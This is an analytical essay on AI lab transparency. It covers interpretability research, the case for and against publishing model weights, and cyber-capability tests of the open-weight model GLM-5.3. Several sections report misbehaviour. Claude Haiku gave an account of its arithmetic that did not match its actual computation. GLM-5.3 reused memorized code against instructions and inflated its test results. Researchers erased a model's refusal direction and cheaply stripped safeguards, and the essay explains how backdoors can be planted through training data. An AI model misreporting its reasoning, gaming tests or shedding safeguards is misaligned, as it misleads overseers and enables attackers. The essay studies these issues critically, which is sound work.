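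Scientists have been open about things they did not understand. In September 2011 the OPERA collaboration measured neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light over the 730 kilometres from CERN to a laboratory in central Italy. The team could not explain the result, so it published its measurements in unusual detail and invited ideas. According to the Royal Society, more than 200 papers tried to explain or debunk the effect. The following February the team announced two possible sources of error, a faulty fibre-optic cable and a problem with its master clock. Later measurements confirmed that neutrinos do not travel faster than light. The OPERA team was open because it published both its evidence and its doubts. But readers of the data could not inspect the faulty equipment, so even with full disclosure of the measurements they depended on the team to find the faults.

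The most ambitious reply is that a lab can publish the model's weights so that other people can explain it. How much this helps depends on how researchers explain a model and how often they succeed.

### How researchers find features

The obvious first step is to find out what activates each unit in the network. This sometimes works in models that recognise images. Amodei describes a unit that detected cars, partly by combining signals from units that detected wheels. But most units in language models respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. Researchers think this happens because a model represents more concepts than it has units, a phenomenon they call superposition.

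Suppose a layer has only two units, and the model represents three concepts as patterns across them:

- law: (1, 0)
- medicine: (0, 1)
- insurance: (0.7, 0.7)

The first unit is active for both law and insurance, so a researcher who watched only that unit would find no single meaning. Watching both units helps, but activations of (0.7, 0.7) could still represent either insurance at strength 1 or law and medicine together, each at strength 0.7.

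To choose between such readings, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild the model's activations from a small number of patterns, called features. Its training reduces this total:

(difference between original and rebuilt activations)² + *λ* × (sum of feature strengths)

The first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises using too many features, and *λ* sets the balance between them. In the example, both readings rebuild the activations exactly, so the autoencoder picks insurance, which has a strength of 1, over law and medicine, whose strengths add up to 1.4. That choice could be wrong, since a passage about a lawsuit against a surgeon concerns law and medicine but may have nothing to do with insurance.

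Researchers then label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most strongly, or have another AI model do so. They check whether a feature affects the model's behaviour by strengthening or suppressing it and watching the output. When Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, Claude began mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations.

Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei believes that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found at most about 3% of the concepts in Sonnet.

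### How researchers trace a circuit

Features show which concepts are active, but not how the model gets from one to the next. A chain of features that does a particular job is called a circuit. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic was then selling to customers. They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, which works in five steps:

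1. Train a replacement for part of the model. For Haiku, the replacement used 30 million features to imitate the layers that process information at each word. The researchers left the attention layers, which move information between words, as they were.
2. Run a prompt through the model and add corrections wherever the replacement's results differ from the original's. Nobody can interpret these corrections, but they show how much the explanation leaves out.
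3. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. The result is a map called an attribution graph.
4. Remove the weak connections, and group features with similar meanings by hand.
5. Test the map on the original model by suppressing or swapping a group of features, then checking whether the answer changes as the map predicts.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the map showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". It also showed a direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

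The last step, testing the map on the original model, is essential because the first four describe an imitation of the model. Rudin objects that an imitation may reach the same answer in a different way.

### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Haiku adds two-digit numbers. For 36 + 59, they found two main paths running in parallel, one that roughly estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit. In the first, features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a feature for a sum near 92. In the second, features for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together the paths gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

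The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method children learn at school, and it gives 95. But when the researchers traced the answer in that conversation, they found the same features as before, which estimate the sum roughly and work out the last digit separately.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, but it learned to do addition as training adjusted its weights towards correct answers. Nothing in that process required its method to match the explanation.

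The traced features were also active in text that was nothing like an arithmetic lesson. One passage cited volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal first appeared in 1960, so volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 helped Haiku predict that year. When the researchers swapped it for a feature that adds a 9 and a 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

This example shows that a lab can't be open about how a model works simply by asking the model and publishing its answer, because the lab could mislead people even while acting in good faith. It is a single example about arithmetic, so it doesn't show that models always describe themselves wrongly.

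### How much researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues estimated that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on Haiku. They chose the prompts and judged the insight themselves, and they say that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the estimate does not mean they understood a quarter of the model. Anthropic adds that a person needs a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

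Their medical examples show the difference between a good trace and a poor one. In one, Haiku read about a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and several other symptoms, and suggested asking about disturbed vision. The prompt did not mention pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, but features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, Haiku suggested asking about poor appetite, which fits a different diagnosis. In another, Haiku suggested asking a tired man with swollen ankles about chest pain. The question was sensible, but the researchers could not tell from the graph whether Haiku had compared the possible diagnoses to arrive at it.

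Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method, though it succeeds on selected prompts, could easily miss a dangerous computation. A search that found nothing would therefore be only modest evidence that a model is safe.

Sparse autoencoders have had mixed results as practical tools. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that a simpler tool, the linear probe, detected harmful requests better than sparse autoencoders did, particularly when the requests were of an unfamiliar kind. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on activations they have already labelled as harmful or harmless. The team gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority as a result.

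A probe can find only what researchers already know to look for, so methods that turn up surprises are also useful. Lindsey and colleagues argue that thinking of the right hypothesis is often the hardest part of the work. When they studied how Claude Haiku writes rhyming verse, they found that after a line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. Anthropic's researchers had expected it to write word by word and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. Suppressing "rabbit" made the model write a line ending in "habit". They found such planning in only about half the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their tools missed it.

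*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (November 2026), lists several faults in sparse autoencoders. Some features never activate, and others duplicate each other. One broad feature may split into several narrow ones. Retraining the autoencoder from a different random start can produce a different set of features, which makes it hard to say whether any one set contains the features the model itself uses.

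The survey covers many newer methods, including ones that describe activations in ordinary language and ones that train models with fewer connections to make them easier to follow. Some researchers still aim for a complete account of a model, while others want tools for particular safety tasks. Yet Barez and colleagues conclude that people do not understand how neural networks work and cannot reliably control them. They warn that the gap between what models can do and what people know about how they work may widen as models grow.

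One reason nobody fully understands these models is the amount of human labour required. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the field's most pressing challenge, because the largest models have too many features for people to study by hand. AI models can label features and test the labels, but people then need a way to check that work.

### What outsiders can explain

Outside researchers have explained parts of models that the developers had not explained themselves. After OpenAI published GPT-2, researchers at the non-profit Redwood Research studied how its smallest version completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They traced the answer, "Mary", to 26 attention heads, components of the model's attention layers. Some heads detected that "John" appeared twice, some suppressed that name, and others copied the remaining one. OpenAI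 made this discovery possible by publishing the model, and did not need to understand the mechanism to do so.

In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models and found that refusal in each one depended largely on a single pattern of activations. Erasing the pattern made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This was more useful than the earlier finding because it taught people outside the labs something general about how safety training works, and more worrying because it also showed them how to undo that training.

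Having a model's weights is often not enough for outside researchers to study it, because building interpretability tools takes a lot of computation. In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its open-weight Gemma 2 models. Google DeepMind reports that training them took about 15% as much computation as training the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion weights. A university group can use these autoencoders to study the models' features without training its own.

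Anthropic has shared its tools for studying models, but not its own models. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that draws attribution graphs for popular open-weight models, and a website where anyone can explore the graphs.

Only Anthropic and people it gives access to can trace circuits in Claude. Lindsey and colleagues published interactive graphs that let readers look for mistakes in the researchers' interpretation. But readers cannot try a new prompt, repeat the experiment that swapped Texas for California, or see the prompts on which the method failed. The study made Claude more transparent, but outsiders still have to trust Anthropic's account of its experiments.

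Studying open models is only a partial substitute for studying closed ones, because mechanisms can differ between models. Anthropic found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. A researcher who studied only the smaller model would have underestimated how much Haiku's handling of French and Chinese overlaps.

Researchers also need the training data to answer some questions. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that without it, researchers cannot link particular weights to the texts that shaped them.

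Published weights let people outside the lab explain some of a model, though slowly and in small parts, and only if someone pays for the tools. The benefit is still larger than the argument from unexplained internals implies, because every finding about GPT-2 or Gemma came from internals that nobody understood when the developers released them.

### Is the black box an excuse?

Amodei and the writer and artist Eryk Salvaggio draw nearly opposite lessons from the fact that nobody fully understands AI models. Amodei considers this an emergency because developers cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour without understanding the mechanisms behind it. He finds it "basically unacceptable" for people to remain ignorant of how very powerful systems work, and urges other companies, naming Google DeepMind and OpenAI, to spend more on interpretability. He opposes laws that would require interpretability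 tests, because the methods are too immature for anyone to know what to require. He would instead require companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability before releasing a model.

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accepts that the workings of a model's connected units are a real mystery and worth studying, but objects that the industry treats things companies understand perfectly well as part of this mystery. A company knows what is in its system prompt, what data it collected, how it assessed that data, and how it alters text entering or leaving the model. Salvaggio calls these design decisions. For example, Grok's distinctive character owed much to a line in its system prompt about challenging mainstream narratives, and xAI could find that line without an interpretability tool such as a sparse autoencoder.

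Salvaggio is right that ignorance of a model's circuits cannot justify secrecy about its data, but it is less clear that labs use this justification. When Anthropic declined to answer 27 of the transparency index's questions, it said the information was proprietary, not unknown. Amodei also asks for more disclosure in his essay. The confusion Salvaggio describes may come more from dramatic news coverage, which uses "black box" to describe everything about AI, than from the reasons companies give when asked specific questions.

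Salvaggio also overstates what people know. According to the essay, language models associate words in a mathematical space, and whatever is most common in the training data is most common in the output. This describes the general principle, but no one could have learned from it that Haiku adds numbers along two paths or chooses a rhyme before starting a line.

Amodei exaggerates in the other direction when he calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, and the pharmacologist John Vane worked out its main mechanism only in 1971. Aspirin also shows how a maker can be open about something it cannot explain. The Royal Society cites an analysis of trial data from 95,000 patients that confirmed aspirin helps people with established heart conditions but cast doubt on whether its benefits outweigh the risk of bleeding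 for others. Doctors could act on that result without knowing how the drug works.

Aspirin is the same simple molecule in every patient, but a chatbot may get a request that no tester has thought of, so test results support weaker conclusions about a language model than about aspirin. This is a reason both to want an explanation of how the model works and to publish the tests in detail.

### What accountability requires

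A lab that promises only to publish its model's weights can do so without understanding the model. A promise to account for the model's conduct may require more, since a lab can hardly account for a serious failure without trying to find the cause.

There is a good case that such a lab should pay for research into how its models work. If a lab could stay silent about whatever it doesn't understand, it would benefit from not investigating. The duty is stronger for a lab that keeps its weights private, because it prevents others from doing the research. Scientists already accept a similar cost. *An intelligently open enterprise* (2012), a blog post that explains the Royal Society's proposals, estimates that preparing data properly for others to examine and reuse takes 1% to 10% of research funding.

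A promise of accountability supports a duty to investigate serious failures by whatever method works best, but not a duty to spend a fixed sum on interpretability. Google DeepMind had good reasons to move away from sparse autoencoders, and a lab might learn more about a particular failure by testing behaviour or searching the training data. Amodei's stated goal that interpretability should reliably detect most model problems by 2027 is not a promise either. In the same essay, he bet only that it would become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years. A company that has publicised such a target should still report whether it met it.

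The duty to admit limits is easier to establish, because admitting them takes little effort, requires no scientific breakthrough and makes a lab's claims "assessable" in the Royal Society's sense. A lab that reports an interpretability result could state how many prompts it tried, how many it could explain and how much of the computation its method left out. Lindsey and colleagues disclosed much of this for Haiku. If they had published only the Dallas and rabbit examples, readers would have overestimated how well Anthropic understands Claude.

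Such admissions matter most when a lab uses interpretability to support a claim about safety. If a system card reported that researchers had examined a model's internals and found no sign of deception, readers would need to know how often the method misses deception. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial understanding as one of the field's risks.

Ananny and Crawford, drawing on earlier work, distinguish "soft" accountability, in which an organisation must answer for its actions, from "hard" accountability, in which someone can also punish it or demand compensation. A lab's promise to admit what it does not understand usually creates soft accountability. In California, a large developer could bring the promise closer to hard accountability by writing it into its safety framework, because the state can fine the developer for breaking that framework.

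## Do safety and security justify keeping weights private?

OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons for withholding the details of GPT-4. Its founders were already debating the safety reason within a month of announcing the company. On 2 January 2016, Musk forwarded his colleagues a message from an unnamed person who had warned him that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might make it worse. The person recommended *Should AI Be Open?*, an essay the blogger Scott Alexander had published two weeks earlier.

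### The race between careful and careless builders

Alexander imagined a careful builder, who will not switch on a powerful AI without knowing how to control it, and a careless one, who will. Suppose the careful builder needs *T* years to get the AI working and another *s* years to make it safe, while the careless builder is *h* years behind. The careful builder finishes after *T* + *s* years and the careless one after *T* + *h* years, so the careful builder wins the race only if

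*h* > *s*

A careful builder who publishes everything lets the others catch up, which brings *h* close to zero. A careless builder then wins even if safety work takes only a little extra time.

Winning matters this much only if the first powerful AI soon becomes too strong for anyone to stop. Alexander acknowledged this. If AI improved slowly and people could control it easily, he thought, openness would prevent a single owner from gaining too much power. Sutskever accepted Alexander's reasoning when he replied that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to building AI.

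The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months, while Amodei has bet that interpretability will become a reliable way to diagnose advanced models within five to ten years. If making AI safe takes close to that long, keeping weights private does not by itself give a careful builder enough time.

Labs and governments now worry more about misuse, in which a person uses a finished model to do harm. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, left loss of control out of their list of risks because they found no substantial evidence that releasing weights makes it worse. Some of them work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its weights, so they are not neutral. But leaving it out fits the evidence from 2026, which is mostly about people using AI to attack computers.

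### The GPT-2 release

In February 2019, OpenAI held back a model for fear of misuse for the first time. It worried that people would use the full version of GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam, so it published a version with about a twelfth as many. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse. Two researchers at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had already built and published their own copy in August, using about $50,000 worth of computing.

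Altman now calls the worry about GPT-2's weights misplaced. The weights did turn out to be harmless, but withholding them may still have been sensible, because OpenAI did not know in February what people would do with the model. Waiting nine months did little harm, and the company could not have taken the weights back once it released them. GPT-2's stories also often became incoherent after a few paragraphs, so its harmlessness is weak evidence about a model that can break into a computer. OpenAI evidently sees the difference, since it kept GPT-5's weights private.

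### What a developer gives up

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer withdraw the model. If the maker of a closed model learns that criminals are using it against hospitals, it can tighten the safeguards or switch the model off. The maker of an open-weight model can delete the file from its own website but not from anyone else's computer. Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot reverse a release. This favours waiting when the danger is uncertain, since a needless delay only postpones the model's use by some months.

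A developer that releases the weights also loses control of the safeguards. A chatbot refuses harmful requests partly because of its training, which is stored in the weights, and partly because of filters that run outside the model. People with their own copy can change the weights and leave out the filters. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests how well models resist prompts designed to trick them. In its July 2026 report on Z.ai's GLM-5.2, CAISI noted that people who run an open-weight model themselves can bypass its safeguards however well it does on such tests.

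Finally, the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what people do with it. A company that runs a closed model can look for patterns of abuse and ban the accounts responsible. The British government's AI Security Institute explains in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that people can run copies of an open-weight model on private systems that nobody monitors. Z.ai had a commercial reason to play down these losses, but its staff and their co-authors describe them in much the same terms.

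Companies do not perfectly control closed models either. Tse and colleagues point out that a company sees only a small part of what its customers do with a model's answers. Private weights can also leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did in March 2023. Thieves could then have a model that most defenders lack.

### The tests of GLM-5.3

These losses matter only if a model can do serious harm. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that on 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of its new model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks of further safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai then released the weights.

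Anthropic published its own tests a month later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced that spring and offered only to selected organisations. The tests, run in isolated environments, checked whether each model could write exploits, which are programs that turn a software flaw into a working attack.

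One test, ExploitBench, uses flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. A model succeeded if it produced a complete exploit. Another test, which Anthropic built, checks whether a model can take full control of what a program does next. The table shows Anthropic's results alongside results from the security firm Irregular and figures that Z.ai published, which Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters.

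| Tester | What the tester measured | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Full control of a program, on 100 tasks | 4% | Mythos Preview: 6% |
| Z.ai | Score on ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
| Z.ai | Finding and confirming flaws, on CyberGym | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |
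| Z.ai | Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 |
| Irregular | Attacks with several stages, completed at least once | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, in a test that was not identical |

In Anthropic's ExploitBench result, the two models' success rates are 12.2% and 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of that 1.5-percentage-point gap would be about 2.3 points, so chance could easily explain it, and the result does not show that either model is better. Z.ai's figure for the same model is more than four times as high, so Z.ai must have scored ExploitBench differently or given the model different conditions.

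The result also depends on which Anthropic model GLM-5.3 is compared with. By August, Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's strongest model for this work, because Mythos 5 had come out in June. Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 about level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws but well behind it at turning them into attacks.

*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers also worked alongside the models. In one session, GLM-5.3 worked for about a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. It found unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an exploit that let a web page read files on the visitor's computer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws. The model worked for eight hours, with 20 minutes of a person's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

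That low price is for Z.ai's own online service, where the company can watch for abuse. A criminal avoiding monitoring would need their own hardware or a host that monitors less. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* points out that running the full model at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. Tse and colleagues therefore expect the risk from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But the Flash version has 320 billion weights, fewer than Llama 3.1 405B, which can run on about $200,000 worth of chips. An organised criminal group could afford that or rent the chips by the hour.

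Fasano and colleagues also found that people could cheaply remove GLM-5.3's safeguards while keeping most of its abilities. Other developers published altered versions within days of the release. The same techniques did not work on Anthropic's safeguarded Claude models.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these findings. It sells access to closed models, GLM-5.3 is a rival that anyone can download, and Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic was considering a stock-market listing when it published the findings. CAISI has nothing to sell, although it belongs to a government that sees China as its main competitor in AI. On 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model released so far. It estimated from its combined cyber benchmark results that the model was about four months behind the best American models, including those available only to vetted users.

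The research group Epoch AI put the gap between open-weight and closed models on cyber at six to seven months. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reached that figure by finding when the best closed models had GLM-5.3's current score. Epoch AI's estimate may differ from CAISI's because the two combine tests differently.

Irregular's findings give reason to doubt some of the scores. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (The Straits Times) reports that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even though Irregular's researchers had told it not to. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the fix for an old flaw may do worse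 on a new one. But memorization cannot explain the browser flaws found in Anthropic's session, because they were previously unknown.

### Marginal risk

Defenders of open weights reply that a release should answer only for the harm it adds. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues made this the centre of their 2024 paper *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They defined marginal risk as the extra risk compared with what people can already do using other technology:

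marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it

An attacker without GLM-5.3 could still hire experts, use an older open-weight model, or try to misuse a closed one. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that human researchers can already find many of the bugs that models such as Mythos find. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating the danger of Mythos, partly because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests.

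Some releases add little by this measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the British and American institutes' tests of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, before its developer published the weights in July 2026. Kimi K3 did not achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

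GLM-5.3 added more risk. It completed 4 of 100 tasks in Anthropic's own test, while Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and the previous GLM completed none, so this ability was new for a model that anyone could download. GPT-5.5 is a poor comparison because OpenAI can monitor its users and block them. The size of the added risk is still uncertain because a laboratory test cannot measure how many criminals will use this ability or how many of their targets will have installed the latest security updates.

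Judging releases by marginal risk can also allow total risk to grow through a series of small increases. Each released model becomes part of what is already available, so the next developer can compare its own model with that one and find only a small increase. Five releases that each raise the risk by 10% together raise it by 61%. To prevent this, a government would need a fixed limit as well. Tse and colleagues propose such limits and accept that they must be stricter for open-weight models than for closed ones, because the developer cannot add protections after release.

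### Defenders and public scrutiny

The skills that let an attacker exploit a flaw also let a programmer find and fix it. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted organisations through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software. Z.ai argues that smaller defenders should have such tools too. A volunteer who maintains widely used software may not be on any lab's list of trusted partners, and a hospital may not want to send its confidential code to an outside company. Both could use an open-weight model, if they could afford to run it. Anthropic's researchers reported the browser flaws they had found with GLM-5.3 to the browser's maintainers.

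Defenders need time as well as tools, because they must find a flaw, write a fix and persuade users to install it, while an attacker needs only one computer without the fix. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start of a few months, which was possible because Anthropic kept the weights private and no open model had caught up. Z.ai gave its vetted security partners two weeks. The safety argument therefore supports delaying the release of weights more strongly than keeping them private permanently.

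Supporters of open source add that public scrutiny makes software safer, because many readers will find bugs that a small team would miss. In *Can Open Be Too Open?*, Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on whether this is true of language models. They considered models whose developers publish the weights, the data, and the training code and documentation, and found that publishing each of these has both benefits and risks for security.

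| What the developer publishes | What an attacker gains | What a defender gains |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | A private copy with removable safeguards, and knowledge that makes attacks more effective | The ability to study activations, run any test and adapt the model |
| Training data | Clues that can improve an attack | A way to look for planted text, and for test questions that the model saw in training |
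| Training pipeline | Knowledge of how the developer filters data and trains the model | Code to check, and the means to repeat part of the training |

The comparison with software fails mainly because language models are harder to repair. A programmer who finds a bug can usually change a few lines of code and send out an update. A language model has no such lines, and Zingg and colleagues report that small repairs, such as a little extra training, do not hold up well against attackers. A thorough repair may require training the model again. Even then, the developer cannot make people replace the copies they already have.

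Deliberately planted flaws are also hard to find. Someone can add a few documents to an enormous training set to give a model a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a particular phrase triggers. People reading the published data could easily miss those documents. Even if they found them, they might not be able to tell whether the developer had planted them or had unknowingly copied them from a website.

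Zingg and colleagues do not recommend full secrecy or any other single level of openness, and they expect the balance to change as tools improve. Their review concerns security, where a discovery helps only if someone can act on it, but public scrutiny has other uses. For example, finding that a model gives worse medical advice in Hindi than in English is useful to patients even if nobody can fix the model right away.

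### Concentrated power

If only a few companies hold the strongest models, those companies decide who may use them, for what purpose and at what price. Tse and colleagues list spreading that power more widely as one of the main benefits of open weights. They also say that open models reduce dependence on single points of failure. A hospital that relies on a closed model has to cope if the company changes it, withdraws it or has an outage, but with an open-weight model it can keep using the version it has tested.

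This is a real drawback of secrecy, but it does not make a dangerous release safe. A government worried about concentrated power could also require closed labs to serve all lawful customers on equal terms, or pay for a public model that stays below a safety limit. Neither would distribute power as widely as releasing the best weights, so people who accept the same test results still disagree. Someone who fears a few powerful companies or governments more than many small attackers will accept more misuse in return for openness. Alexander recognised this trade-off in 2015.

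### How far the safety argument reaches

Labs often cite safety for keeping a model "closed", but they withhold several different things, and publishing each has its own risks.

The argument for keeping weights private is strongest when a model could do more harm than any model people can already download. The estimates for GLM-5.3 suggest that this is true of a leading closed model for about four to seven months, at least in cybersecurity, after which the argument weakens. Claude Opus 4.6 failed every task in the test where GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4%, so Opus 4.6's weights would probably give a computer attacker little that GLM-5.3 does not. OpenAI still keeps the weights of GPT-4 private, though the model dates from March 2023. A lab could reply that an old model might help with other kinds of attack, such as making a biological weapon, or that its weights might help people attack newer models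 built in a similar way. Either could be a good reason, but a lab that relies on it should publish evidence for it.

The safety case for keeping a model's architecture private is weaker. To misuse a description of a network, someone would first have to train one, which takes data, chips and skilled staff. The relevant danger is the one Alexander described, that a careless builder will catch up. That danger could justify withholding a new method that made models much more capable, and Anthropic gives a similar reason for not publishing most of its capabilities research. It hardly justifies withholding the number of weights or the general design, since Z.ai, Meta and others release networks whose design anyone can inspect.

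Safety is a stronger reason to withhold some kinds of information about training data than others. A lab has good reason to withhold people's private records, or pathogen-making instructions that it removed before training. It may also want to hide exactly how it filters web pages, because someone who knew the filter could write harmful text that gets past it. A list of the main sources carries much less risk. Zingg and colleagues also discuss the fear of lawsuits, but lawsuits are a legal risk to the company, and reducing that risk does not protect the public from attackers.

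Safety is a poor reason to withhold test results, and often a reason to publish them. Anthropic and CAISI told the public how capable GLM-5.3 was without publishing a working exploit. A lab can also report how often testers got past its safeguards without publishing the prompts they used. It may keep test questions private so that later models do not learn the answers. But a company that asks people to accept closed weights because its model is dangerous needs to show the danger. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it relied on new flaws the model had found as evidence of its abilities, because no public test was hard enough to measure them. Anthropic later worked with the makers of two new tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, to publish scores, so outsiders could compare Mythos with other models instead of relying on Anthropic's description.

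A lab's energy use has almost no value to an attacker, because it would not help anyone break into a computer. It does reveal the scale of training, which a competitor might find useful. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and draws 1,400 watts, including its share of the power for servers and cooling. That is about 2.9 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. If a developer disclosed that training took 10 gigawatt-hours, or 3.6 × 10¹³ joules, a rival could calculate that it involved about 10²⁵ operations. A lab might reasonably hide the electricity supply of a particular building to protect it from sabotage and still publish the company's total energy use.

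Safety can justify a delay in publishing incident reports. A report that explains how someone defeated a safeguard may help others do the same before the developer has fixed it. The Flash experiment shows that the danger continues after publication, since the model started from flaws that were already public. Software companies regularly face this problem and still publish their flaws, because users who don't know about a flaw have no reason to install the update. An AI lab could follow the same practice by telling regulators at once, then telling the public what happened, who was harmed and what it has changed. California has adopted only the first step, since the incident reports it receives stay exempt from its public records law even after the developer has fixed the problem.

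## Does competition justify hiding methods and reasoning text?

Some of what labs withhold would help a competitor far more than an attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cites both competition and safety as reasons for omitting the model's size and architecture, hardware, amount of computation, training data and training method. OpenAI did confirm that GPT-4 was a Transformer, trained on public and licensed data and refined using people's judgements of its answers.

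One of the main results in the report shows what readers lost. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's final error shortly after training began, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation. It fitted a curve to the smaller models,

*L*(*C*) = *aC*ᵇ + *c*

where *L* is the error and *C* the amount of computation, and extended the curve to GPT-4. But OpenAI did not publish the values of *a*, *b* and *c*, and it drew the graph in units that set GPT-4's computation to 1. Other scientists could see that the prediction had worked, but they could neither check it nor use it.

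OpenAI planned to share more details with third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency. It did not name the third parties or say when it would share the details. Because it cited both competition and safety for the whole list of withheld details, readers could not tell which ones it considered dangerous and which it withheld only for competitive reasons.

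### The commercial case

A lab pays for many failed experiments before it finds a training method that works. A rival that reads a good description of the method can skip the failures. Suppose a lab spends *C* dollars on a new method, earns an extra *m* dollars a month while nobody else has it, and stays ahead for *L* months. The work pays for itself only if

*m* × *L* > *C*

If a method costs a lab $600 million and brings in $50 million a month while the lab stays ahead, the lab needs a one-year lead to break even. If publishing the method cuts that lead to four months, the lab brings in $200 million and has a net loss of $400 million.

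In 2017, when most leading AI developers still published freely, the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this argument in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*. He traced it to an economic tradition that goes back to Joseph Schumpeter. Ideas are easy to share once someone has them, so society gains in the short run if everyone can use them. But companies may invest less in finding new ideas if they cannot profit from a temporary monopoly.

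Bostrom also listed reasons why companies would still do research in the open. Copying takes time, so the inventor keeps a short lead. A company may own something that the idea makes more valuable, as when a software firm gives away a program and sells support for it. Talented researchers prefer employers that let them publish, because publishing builds their reputations. Sutskever also defended sharing "for recruitment purposes".

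Bostrom distinguished between a rule that forces every developer to be more open and one lab's decision to be more open than its rivals. He thought such a rule could reduce research spending across the industry, and he could not say whether it would speed up or slow down progress. He thought it plausible that one lab's openness would speed up progress, since other companies would keep their incentives to do research. The commercial argument is therefore stronger against a law requiring openness than against a single lab's promise to be open. If OpenAI had kept publishing its methods, it would have borne most of the cost itself.

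Bostrom was more worried about the effect of openness on a race to build extremely advanced AI. If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their data and computing power, so more of them stay close to the front. Like Scott Alexander, he feared that the leader could then not pause for safety work without being overtaken. He added that the leader would also be overtaken if it adopted a safety measure that made its AI worse. If a safe system ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a leader with a large advantage might use the safe one for a while, but a leader just ahead of its rivals would lose its place by doing so.

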